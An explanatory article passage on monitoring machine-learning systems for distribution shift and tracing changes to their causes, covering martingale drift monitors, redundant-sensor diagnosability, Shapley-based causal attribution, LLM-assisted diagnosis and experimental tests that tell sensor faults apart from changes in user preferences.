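The monitor alerts when the score reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped at 100 would leave with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 1% limit covers the whole run, whereas a two-sample test adds to the risk of a false alarm each time staff repeat it.

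Even a perfect network needs 13 right guesses in a row to raise an alert, because 12 bring the score only to about 95, which is below the alert threshold. A wrong guess lowers the score 1.6 times as much as a right guess raises it, so the score tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. A network that is right 80% of the time takes about 26 steps to raise an alert, and one that is right 60% of the time may never raise one.

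Luo and colleagues designed the monitor for gradual changes over repeated episodes, such as an aircraft's taxi runs. It is not meant to stop the aircraft mid-run when something sudden happens. They point out that nobody can guarantee how soon a monitor will detect a change, since it may be extremely small.

### Two monitors on a taxiing aircraft

Hindy and colleagues run several of these monitors at once. For the taxiing aircraft from the first section, one monitor checks the images and another checks the model's outputs, which are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. Because they expect a worn camera to change only the images, an alert on the images alone suggests a sensor fault, and the remedy is a new camera. An alert on the outputs suggests a new environment, and the remedy is to collect more data and retrain the model with extra weight on the latest examples.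 Each monitor has a 1% risk of a false alarm, so using two brings the risk to up to 2%.

The researchers tested this in a flight simulator with 1,000 taxi runs of about 30 images each. They simulated a failing camera by adding more and more noise to the images, and a new environment by switching to images from New York's JFK airport. They also tested the method on a robot that glides almost without friction over a granite table and steers by camera towards a docking target. For the robot, the new environment was a starting position about a metre from the old one.

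The table gives the average number of steps before an alert. The older method (Vovk, 2020) also uses martingales, but it bets on how unusual each new case is instead of training a network to recognise new data.

| Change | Hindy and colleagues | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, noisy camera | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| Aircraft, new airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| Robot, noisy camera | 23.45 | 31.9 |
| Robot, new starting position | 18.20 | 58.3 |

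Over 100 trials with the aircraft, both methods detected every change and gave no false alarms. The network's average of 14.92 steps is close to the minimum of 13, so it made only about one wrong guess per run. Without a repair, the aircraft left the runway after about 105 steps with the noisy camera and 85 at the new airport. The older method therefore also detected the changes in time on average, but it left fewer steps for a repair.

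The robot was real, but its camera fault was not. The researchers added the noise to recorded images afterwards.

They also measured how much the right diagnosis helps. The aircraft model had an average squared error of 0.17 before each change. The table shows the error after different responses.

| Change | No response | Retraining on all data equally | Remedy for the other change | Right remedy |
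|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Replacing the camera hardly helps at a new airport. Retraining helps with a noisy camera, but far less than replacing the camera does. The 0.175 is not surprising, since a new camera in this simulation presumably just produces images without noise.

In a longer simulation of 1,000 steps, a change occurred every 100 steps on average and could crash the aircraft within 45 steps. The aircraft never crashed with the monitors, but it crashed 5.6 times on average with scheduled maintenance that applied every remedy once every 100 steps. That is close to the expected number, since about ten changes would occur and 55% of them would come more than 45 steps before the next maintenance. Maintenance every 50 steps gave a lower average error than the monitors (0.248 compared with 0.281)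 but still led to 3.8 crashes.

### Where the diagnosis can go wrong

The rule about inputs and outputs did not hold exactly even in the simulator. When Hindy and colleagues let the monitors run on after the first alert, both of them eventually alerted to both changes:

| Change | Steps to alert, monitor on images | Steps to alert, monitor on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 15.51 | 26.15 |
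| New airport | 22.72 | 16.41 |

The diagnosis therefore depends on which monitor alerts first. For these two changes, the first alert identified the change correctly in every trial. A third monitor tracks brightness, using the internal features of an image network that react most strongly to it. When the researchers halved the images' brightness, this monitor alerted first in 89% of trials and the general image monitor in the rest. The brightness monitor never alerted to noise or to the new airport, so an alert from it is more specific evidence.

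The order of the alerts also depends on how quickly each network learns. Images from a new airport differ from the old ones, so a better image network might recognise them almost every time and alert after 13 steps. The output monitor takes 16.41 steps on average, so the image network would alert first and the engineers would replace a working camera.

The experiments simulated a sensor fault with noise (the paper also calls it blur), which at first leaves the model enough information for a rough estimate. They did not test a blackout, in which every image is black and the model gives the same estimate each time. The output network can learn to recognise this constant value very quickly, so the two monitors may alert at about the same step. Engineers who take the output alert as a sign of a new airport would then collect black images and retrain the model on them.

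In the packing house, the diagnosis would depend on what counts as a step. After the camera fails, every new grade is "sound", while one old grade in ten is "bruised". If each step compares one old grade with one new one, the network can identify the old grade only when it is "bruised". It has to guess the other nine times in ten, so it is right 55% of the time, below the 62% needed, and the output monitor has less than a 7% chance of ever alerting. The image monitor alerts alone, which correctly suggests a sensor fault. But if each step compares batches of 50 grades, nearly every old batch contains a bruised apple and no new one does. Both monitors then alert after about 13 batches, which wrongly suggests a new environment.

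By the two-worlds argument, neither monitor can detect a preference change that leaves the inputs the same. A monitor on purchases could react to such a change, but prices and seasons also affect purchases.

Changes that begin late are harder to detect because the score slowly shrinks while nothing changes. One right and one wrong guess together multiply it by 0.79. After 100 normal steps, the score is typically about 0.000006, and an alert requires about 44 right guesses in a row. After 1,000 normal steps, an alert requires about 330. In the test with the noisy camera, the fault began at the first step, so the average of 14.92 does not include this delay. Operators can reset the score to 1 at regular intervals, but each reset adds up to 1% to the risk of a false alarm.

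### Allowing for harmless changes in the inputs

When labels are available, two monitors can also separate concept drift from covariate shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one test martingale for the inputs and another, the main monitor, for the model's errors.

For each new case, the main monitor calculates a score, such as the gap between the prediction and the true label. It then finds p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as large. This share is called a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor bets on p and multiplies its money by

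1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. A bet on unusually large errors has ε = −1. It multiplies the money by 1.4 if p is 0.1 and by 0.6 if p is 0.9.

On its own, this bet would also win when the inputs change harmlessly. So once the input monitor detects a change, the main monitor reweights the old cases to match the new mix of inputs, as in the earlier example of apples with dark marks. A small network estimates the weights as new cases arrive. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are right, p is again evenly spread and the main monitor raises no alarm.

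Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible results with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| alert | quiet | mild covariate shift | more of the patients are young adults |
| alert | alert | extreme covariate shift | the patients are much older than those in the training data |
| quiet | alert | concept drift | a new microbe is especially dangerous to children |

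These examples are hypothetical, but the researchers also tested the method on real data. In one experiment, they altered the brightness of some photographs. An unweighted monitor raised an alarm at the mildest setting, where fewer than half of the photographs were altered, while the weighted monitor did so only at the strongest setting, where 70% were. These results are averages over only five runs.

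In other experiments, they introduced concept drift and compared the main monitor with a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that directly tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true answer. The table gives the number of cases before an alert, averaged over 200 runs.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Tracking the errors directly |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
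| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Unweighted martingales were about as fast, so the weights cost almost nothing in speed.

The model can become less accurate without triggering the main monitor. In the first section's example of an outdoor camera, a larger share of night images lowers accuracy from 96.6% to 84%. The weighted old cases predict exactly this fall, so p stays evenly spread and the main monitor does not alert. Operators who care about accuracy have to track it separately.

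The diagnosis is also reliable only when one thing changes at a time. If the clothes shop's customers change their tastes while an advertisement brings in younger ones, both monitors may alert, and engineers following the rule would attribute everything to the inputs. A dead camera would probably also trigger both monitors and get the same diagnosis, since black images are unlike any in the training data. Calling this "extreme covariate shift" is not quite right, because P(y|x) may have changed too, but the label does direct the engineers to the inputs. A change in preferences alone should trigger only the main monitor, but only if the shop learns what its customers wanted, which it usually does not.

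To detect late changes, Prinster and colleagues can start a new bet at every step and alert when the combined winnings pass a threshold. This weakens the guarantee from a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a minimum average time before one, which they set at 20,000 cases in their tests.

Conformal monitors can also detect changes late, according to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026). Cases that arrive after a change join the ones used for comparison, so large errors gradually come to look normal. The paper reports that the median delay of one such monitor grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal samples. A similar situation arises when a sensor fails after months of good service.

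### Comparing redundant sensors

A system with several sensors for the same quantity can sometimes identify a faulty one from a single set of readings. If two thermometers on a machine show 60 °C and 70 °C, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third thermometer also shows 70 °C, the first is faulty, provided that no more than one has failed.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, generalise this to the many modules of a self-driving car. They build on research that began in the 1960s on computers whose processors check one another. Their diagnostic graph has a point for each module and an arrow for each test that one module performs on another. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as no more than t modules are faulty. For a system of n modules, this requires

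n ≥ 2t + 1

With only 2t modules, half of them could be faulty and report one another as sound. Each half would then report the other as faulty, and the results would be the same whichever half was actually faulty. Two modules are therefore too few to identify any fault, three are enough to identify one, and five are enough to identify two.

Each module also needs at least t others to test it, and the tests must connect groups of modules well enough. Five modules in a ring, each testing only the next, can identify one fault but not two.

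The modules can measure different things. Software that estimates a car's motion from camera images can reject a very dark image, and a map can show that a satellite position lies in water. In the paper's example, 11 modules work out a car's position. That many modules would be enough to identify five faults, but the available tests allow the system to identify only one.

Comparisons over time can raise this number. Antonante and colleagues add tests between three successive moments for the fastest modules in their example, which report 100 times a second. This part of the system goes from 1-diagnosable to 3-diagnosable. However, the graph treats one module at three moments as three modules, so a sensor that stays dead throughout counts as three faults, the most that can be diagnosed. The gain is therefore greater for brief faults than for a lasting blackout.

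### Sensors that fail together

The condition for three sensors, that at most one has failed, is realistic only if they seldom fail together. Suppose each of three cameras fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, two or more fail at once about 0.03% of the time. If a low sun also blinds all three 0.5% of the time, joint failures become about 18 times as common.

When several sensors fail together, they can also make a working sensor look faulty. If glare makes three cameras show an empty road while a radar detects a lorry, a majority vote would identify the radar as faulty. The cars in the Tesla investigation monitor the road with cameras alone, so they have no radar reading to compare.

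Possenti and colleagues mention a diagnostic method that assumes the radar has no faults and uses it to check the camera and lidar. This assumption gives a way to decide which sensor is faulty when two disagree, but if the radar detects an object that isn't there, the method may wrongly identify a working camera as faulty.

Different hardware may not be enough if the software makes similar mistakes. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), the errors of neural networks may be related even when the networks use different sources of data, though the paper's findings do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

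Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tested fault diagnosis on Baidu Apollo, the self-driving system from the earlier fault tests, in a driving simulator. They compared the obstacles reported by the camera, lidar, radar and fusion software, two at a time, with 18 tests for missing obstacles, wrong positions and wrong types. The number of faults that these tests are guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are:

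| Behaviour of each test | Faults it is possible to identify with certainty |
|---|---|
| Fails whenever something it checks is wrong | up to 5 |
| May pass if everything it checks is wrong | up to 3 |
| May pass if anything it checks is wrong | 0 |

The last kind is the easiest to build, so the researchers also tried a method that allows for uncertainty by learning from examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then working out which faults are most likely. It correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. A simple rule that always attributes the fault to the less trusted source, for example the camera before the lidar and the lidar before the radar, was correct for 92.4%. Both percentages are high partly because most possible faults are absent at any moment. The learned method detected 67% of the faults that occurred, and 85% of the faults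 it reported were real.

In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so their comparison failed and the monitor raised an alarm. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar missed it too, so its output matched the camera's and the alarm stopped for a few metres.

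## Tracing a change to its cause

Monitors on a model's inputs and outputs narrow down where a change began, but a sensor fault and a preference change can leave exactly the same numbers in a log. Suppose a shopping app recommends offers from nearby shops. It knows the location of 80% of its users, who click on an offer in 6% of their visits. The other 20% see general offers and click in 1% of visits. The overall click rate is

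0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%

One week it falls to 4%. Any of these events could be the cause:

- Location outage: the app loses the location of some users, so the share without one rises from 20% to 40%. The newly affected users see general offers and click in 1% of visits.
- Preference change: users with a known location lose some of their interest in nearby offers and click in 4.75% of visits.
- Frozen location: for a quarter of the users with a "known" location, the app keeps using an old position. They see offers from a town they have left and click in 1% of visits.

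In the last case, the average click rate among users with a "known" location is ¾ × 6% + ¼ × 1% = 4.75%.

| | Share with known location | Their click rate | Click rate of the others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Location outage | 60% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| Preference change | 80% | 4.75% | 1% | 4% |
| Frozen location | 80% | 4.75% | 1% | 4% |

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, give a formula that companies use to split such a change. For each group of users, it adds a share effect and a rate effect:

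(new share − old share) × (group's old rate − old overall rate) + (group's new rate − group's old rate) × new share

For the outage, the share effects are −0.2 × (6 − 5) = −0.2 points and 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8 points, which together account for the whole 1-point fall. For the preference change, the share effects are zero and the rate effect is −1.25 × 0.8 = −1 point. The split therefore distinguishes the outage from the preference change. It doesn't distinguish the frozen location from the preference change, because its inputs are the same in both cases.

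The problem is that the log stores only whether the app has a location. If it also stored the time of each position reading, engineers could compare users with recent readings to users with old ones. They would find that users with recent readings still click in 6% of visits, which rules out a general loss of interest.

A clear share effect doesn't prove there was an outage, because the share of users without a location also rises if people switch off location sharing, which is another kind of preference change. The formula also doesn't establish cause and effect. Suppose the outage happens but users don't care where the offers come from, so those who lose their location still click in 6% of visits. The overall rate stays at 5% and nobody has changed their behaviour, but the formula gives a share effect of −1 point and a rate effect of +1 point.

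### Swapping old mechanisms for new ones

A causal graph makes the assumptions about cause and effect explicit. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the app, an arrow runs from location status to clicks. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes, and the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

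P(location status, click) = P(location status) × P(click | location status)

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) finds the source of a change by replacing the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and recalculating the quantity of interest, such as the average click rate, after each replacement.

The order matters if several mechanisms have changed. Suppose the location outage and the preference change happen together. The click rate is then 0.6 × 4.75% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.25%, a fall of 1.75 percentage points.

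| Order of replacement | Due to location status | Due to clicks given location status |
|---|---|---|
| Location status first | −1 | −0.75 |
| Clicks first | −0.75 | −1 |
| Average | −0.875 | −0.875 |

The averages are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In general, the Shapley value of mechanism j is the average of

v(T and j) − v(T)

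over all possible orders, where T is the set of mechanisms replaced before j and v is the change they produce together. The values always add up to the whole change. The number of sets doubles with each mechanism, from 1,024 for ten mechanisms to about 17 billion for 34, so software for large systems has to approximate the average.

Budhathoki's team tested the method on simulated systems of two to five variables, in which the last variable was the sum of the others plus noise. They shifted the averages of randomly chosen variables, so they knew how much each had contributed. With 500 observations and a linear model of the mechanisms, the errors in the estimated contributions added up to 0.29 on average, for shifts of 1 to 5. A more flexible model, which had to learn that the relations were linear, did worse. In every test, they gave the method the correct causal graph.

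They then applied it to 30,718 people in the 1994 US census data to explain why men earned more than women. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. The method attributed nearly all of the difference to men and women with the same education working in different occupations. The data record only whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, so the method explained the gap between the shares of men and women above that line. Nobody knows the correct answer for this case. The graph also leaves out other possible causes, such as working hours, so the method could not attribute any of the gap to them.

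The method has the same weakness when the location is frozen. If the graph has no variable for the age of a location reading, the method attributes the whole fall to the mechanism for clicks. This correctly describes the log, since P(click | location status) did change, but a manager would probably read it as a loss of interest.

People who know the system have to supply most of the graph, because data alone usually fit several graphs. Because of random variation, two samples from an unchanged mechanism also give slightly different estimates, and the method then attributes part of the change to that mechanism. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether a variable still differs between the two periods after accounting for its direct causes. If it does not, they set its mechanism's contribution to zero.

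### When a price rise looks like lost interest

The simple formula and the causal method can disagree in practice. Zhou's team at Amazon applied both to two years of daily data from an online shop. For one seller, the methods swapped the contributions of page views and the conversion rate, which is the share of views that lead to a purchase. The correct answer was unknown, so the team then used simulations in which a product's price affected how many units people bought.

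An invented example shows the problem. A shop raises the price of its trousers from €10 to €12, and weekly sales fall from 100 pairs to 80. Revenue falls from €1,000 to €960. The simple formula for revenue attributes 2 × 100 = +€200 to the price and −20 × 12 = −€240 to the number of sales. Suppose the old data show that 80 customers would have bought the trousers at €12 all along, so their preferences haven't changed. The formula still makes it look as if customers like the trousers less.

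Zhou and colleagues correct this by calculating the contribution of sales as

(actual sales − sales expected at the new price) × new price

where the expected sales come from the old relation between price and sales. In the example, this gives (80 − 80) × 12 = 0, and the price gets the whole −€40.

In simulations by Zhou's team, the simple formula wrongly identified sales as a cause when only the price had changed, while the corrected formula and the Shapley method were both close to the truth. When price and demand changed together, the corrected formula was closest. The team argue that Shapley values average over causal orders that make no sense, because in the simulated shop price can affect sales but sales cannot affect price. The correction requires knowing the causal order, which was known in the simulations.

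The corrected formula is also about 400 times faster than the Shapley method in a comparable set-up, taking 1.6 seconds for a system of more than 130 measures. The Shapley method was unreliable with 30 daily observations, so it may not identify the cause of a change that happened last month.

### Dividing up a rise in errors

A changed mechanism can leave a model's accuracy the same or even improve it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses Shapley values to divide the change in the model's performance, rather than the change in the data, among the mechanisms. To estimate how the model would perform if only some mechanisms had changed, it reweights the old labelled cases, as in the earlier example of apples with dark marks.

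Suppose y = x + noise and the model predicts x, the best possible prediction. Later, the average of x rises from 0 to 2, its variance stays at 1, and the relation becomes y = 1.5x + noise. The model's predictions are now off by an additional 0.5x, so its average squared error rises by 0.25 × (1 + 2²) = 1.25.

| What changes | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | 0 |
| Relation only | 0.25 |
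| Both | 1.25 |

The Shapley value is 0.5 for the inputs and 0.75 for the relation. The change in inputs would have been harmless alone, but it gets 40% of the blame because it makes the change in the relation more harmful. These shares do not show how much a remedy would help. Retraining the model on the new relation would remove the whole rise of 1.25, and restoring the old inputs would remove 1.

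Zhang's team tested the method on US intensive-care records. They removed some of the older patients from the data for four Midwestern hospitals, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths, and applied it to 250 patients from four Southern hospitals. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age.

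To act on the diagnosis, the researchers added more older Midwestern patients to the training data. The model's score in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the two regions' data together or on the 250 Southern patients alone. The result is good evidence that the diagnosis was useful, though the team knew that age was one cause because they had created most of the age difference themselves. The correct share is unknown, so the test can't confirm the 29.5% figure. Zhang's team report that their method found the correct attributions on three other datasets with known causes, and that simpler methods did not.

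In another test, they trained tumour detectors on tissue images from each of five hospitals and applied them to the other four. The method attributed most of the loss of accuracy to differences in the images, P(x), and little to differences in how images relate to diagnoses, P(y|x). *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends this approach to models that outline lesions in brain scans. It separates the effect of a new scanner from that of radiologists who draw the outlines differently, which is close to separating a sensor change from a preference change.

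The method of Zhang and colleagues requires labels from both periods, a known graph with every variable recorded, and examples in the old data of every kind of input in the new data. A dead camera violates the last condition, and so does a frozen location if the old data contain no stale readings. Splitting the log by the age of the location reading would still show that only users with stale readings click less, but the method would have no old click rate for such users as a comparison.

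### A map from the sensor to the decision

Attribution needs a graph of the whole system, and companies rarely have one. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose that they draw one, which the paper calls an ML System Map. It covers the software, the model and the world outside, and it helps engineers answer three questions in turn:

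| Question | View of the map | What the view contains |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the system is responsible, and which team should investigate? | ML system view | the final output of each part, such as input data, predictions and decisions |
| Which component of that part could have caused the change? | Subsystem view | each processing step, with conditions such as the model version and the age of the data |
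| If the software is not the cause, could a change in the world explain it? | Environment view | real-world causes, such as the ages of users or the quality of a service |

In the paper's example, a company predicts which customers are about to leave and decides which special offers to send them. When the ranking of the offers shifts, engineers calculate Shapley values in the first view and find that the change comes from the data on customer activity, so they open the view of the pipeline that produces these data. If the values there point to errors in reading the raw activity logs, the search ends. If they point to the raw activity counts at the pipeline's entrance, the engineers turn to the environment view. A known cause, such as a service outage, might explain why customers became less active. If none does, the result is "cannot determine", meaning the cause could be an unrecorded outside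 event or a fault that the search missed.

In the shopping app, such a search would probably trace the location outage to a software component. It could also find the frozen location if the map included the age of each reading. Without that variable, the search would probably return "cannot determine", as it would for a preference change with no recorded cause. That result is still more useful than one from a method that always divides the entire change among the variables it has, because engineers would know not to retrain the model yet.

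Leest and colleagues present the maps as a proposal, with an invented example and no experiments. They call for tests on simulated systems with incomplete maps, case studies in companies and a comparison of attribution methods. The maps need a record of how each observation moves through the system, from raw data to decision, but current tools usually trace whole tables or columns. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such records identify the responsible component but don't measure its effect on the model. It instead tests data faults and population changes together.

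### Context beyond the model's own data

Engineers often diagnose a change with information that the model never receives. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop whose younger users suddenly seem to visit fewer pages. If an advertising campaign has brought in older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed what young people do, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the format of the data, the pipeline needs repair. The page counts alone do not distinguish these causes, but a campaign calendar, news about competitors and the pipeline's error logs might.

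Their survey reviews 94 studies published between 2009 and 2024 and counts the kinds of context they use. Some studies appear in several rows of the table.

| Context | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and expected patterns in the data | nobody can be active for more than 168 hours a week | 25 |
| Groups of users or objects | users aged 18 to 25 | 19 |
| Outside conditions | weather, public holidays | 10 |
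| Graphs of relations between variables | age affects activity | 10 |
| Business results | revenue, customers who stay | 10 |
| Measured condition of the data pipeline | time since the last update | 5 |
| Expert judgements on request | a specialist checks an uncertain prediction | 5 |
| Written comments from users | a complaint about a recommendation | 3 |

The app's engineers would need information about the pipeline's condition or comments from users to tell a frozen location from a preference change, and both are rare in these studies. They may not be rare in companies, since the survey counts only published research. Interviews cited in the survey suggest that much of this information exists only in chat messages and personal notes, so the engineer who receives an alert may not know about last week's software update.

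### Software that proposes causes and tests remedies

Language models could do some of this detective work. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, describe a system called H-LLM that works in four stages:

1. Monitoring: a statistical test detects a change.
2. Diagnosis: a language model receives numerical summaries of the data before and after the change. It proposes possible causes, each with its evidence and a confidence score.
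3. Adaptation: the language model proposes remedies for these causes, such as removing corrupted records and retraining.
4. Testing: the system tries each remedy on recent data and applies the best one, provided that it beats doing nothing.

In one diagnosis, the language model flagged that the lowest insulin value in the new data was negative, which is impossible, and proposed data-entry errors as the explanation, with a confidence of 10 out of 10.

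The researchers simulated patient records for a model that predicts diabetes. They changed how the inputs related to the disease and, at the same time, corrupted 5% of the values in some columns. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Corrupted columns | No retraining | Retraining on the new data | H-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 70% | 93% |
| 4 | 44% | 69% | 87% |
| 8 | 45% | 50% | 68% |

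H-LLM did better because it removed records it flagged as corrupt before retraining. On five other datasets, in which the researchers multiplied some input values by a constant, it beat the best of the other methods by 2 to 23 percentage points. The researchers created all of these faults themselves, and many would be easy to spot in a summary of the data. In a separate test, the diagnoses became more accurate as the corruption became more obvious. The main comparisons also left out a simple schema check, which would have caught a negative insulin value without a language model.

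The testing stage can catch a bad remedy, but a remedy can also pass the tests for the wrong reason. Suppose the app predicts how likely each user is to click, and its location data stops updating. A retrained model learns that users with a recorded location click in 4.75% of visits. Its predictions are more accurate on average than the old prediction of 6%, so retraining tests better than doing nothing, but a quarter of these users still see offers from the wrong town. Engineers cannot tell from stored data how many of them would click if the app had their correct location.

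### Tests that create the missing evidence

When the log fits two explanations equally well, engineers can run a test whose result would differ between them. For the app, the simplest test is to request a new position from the phones of 20 randomly chosen users with a known location and compare each with the stored one. If a quarter of the locations are frozen and those users have since moved, about five positions will differ, and the chance that all 20 match is only 0.3%. If preferences changed instead, all 20 should match. The test uses a little battery power and an engineer's time, and it needs the users' permission.

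Engineers who find frozen locations can test whether they caused the fall in clicks by refreshing the location of a random half of the users and leaving the rest alone. If the freeze is the whole cause, the click rate returns to 6% in the refreshed half and stays at 4.75% in the other. If a preference change is the whole cause, both halves stay at 4.75%. With one visit per user, a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the test takes about 4,000 users in each half. The main drawback is that half of the users have to wait for the repair.

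This kind of test also works for physical sensors. In the packing house, a worker can put an apple with a known bruise under the camera and check the grade. This would reveal a dead camera, a frozen image and even the swapped cables, because the apple would appear in the images from the neighbouring belt. Electronic self-tests cover less, since a camera with mud on its lens can pass them. Workers can also exchange two cameras. If the fault moves with the camera, the camera is faulty; otherwise, they can check the cable, the lamp or the software. Either test stops the line for a few minutes, and an exchange requires a record of which camera went where.

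Engineers can check the software by running stored inputs from before the change through the current system and comparing the results with the old ones. Any difference must come from the software or the model, unless the system gives random results or depends on something else that has changed, such as stock levels. This replay actually makes the swap that the Shapley calculation can only estimate.

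A replay can reveal only faults in the processing steps that come after the point of recording. If the app froze the locations by mishandling new messages from the phones, replaying the raw messages would reproduce the fault. If the phones sent old positions, or the engineers stored only the processed locations, the replay would show no fault, just as it would after a preference change. Replaying usually takes little computing, but the company has to store raw inputs in advance, and a history of people's movements is sensitive.

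A service can also choose items without using location for a small, random share of users. Suppose these items normally get clicks in 2% of visits by users with a known location. A frozen location doesn't affect which of these items appear, so the rate stays at 2%. If users have lost interest in offers generally, the rate should fall in the same proportion as their other clicks, to about 1.6%. If they now want something else, some of these items should do better than before. Those clicks would also help to retrain the model, since without them a feedback loop can keep the service from showing the items that users now want.

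Random exposure is the most demanding of these tests. To detect a fall in the click rate from 2% to 1.6%, the app needs about 12,500 random showings from before the change and as many from after it. The first batch loses about 500 clicks, because random items get clicks in 2% of visits instead of 6%, and the second loses somewhat fewer. A service that starts random showings only after the fall has no earlier rate for comparison. The test would also miss a preference change that affects only nearby offers.

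Finally, the app can ask its users a factual question, such as whether the shops on the screen are nearby, which they can answer more reliably than a question about their changing tastes. If 5% of people respond, 2,000 requests produce 100 answers. If a quarter of the locations are frozen, about 25 of those answers will report the wrong town. People who see useless offers may close the app sooner, but even if they respond half as often as the others, they will make up about 14% of the answers. The drawback is the annoyance of 2,000 interruptions.

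| Test | After a preference change | With frozen locations | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request new positions | they match the stored ones | about a quarter differ | yes |
| Refresh a random half | clicks stay at 4.75% | clicks return to 6% in that half | yes |
| Replay stored inputs | same results as before | different results only if the fault lies in the replayed software | sometimes |
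| Show random items | their click rate changes | their click rate stays the same | usually, with earlier data |
| Ask users about the shops | few report the wrong town | many report the wrong town | yes |

Both causes can also occur at once. Suppose refreshing the locations raises the click rate from 4.75% to 5.5%. The freeze then accounts for 0.75 of the 1.25 percentage points lost among users with a known location, or 60%. The engineers still have to explain the other 40%.
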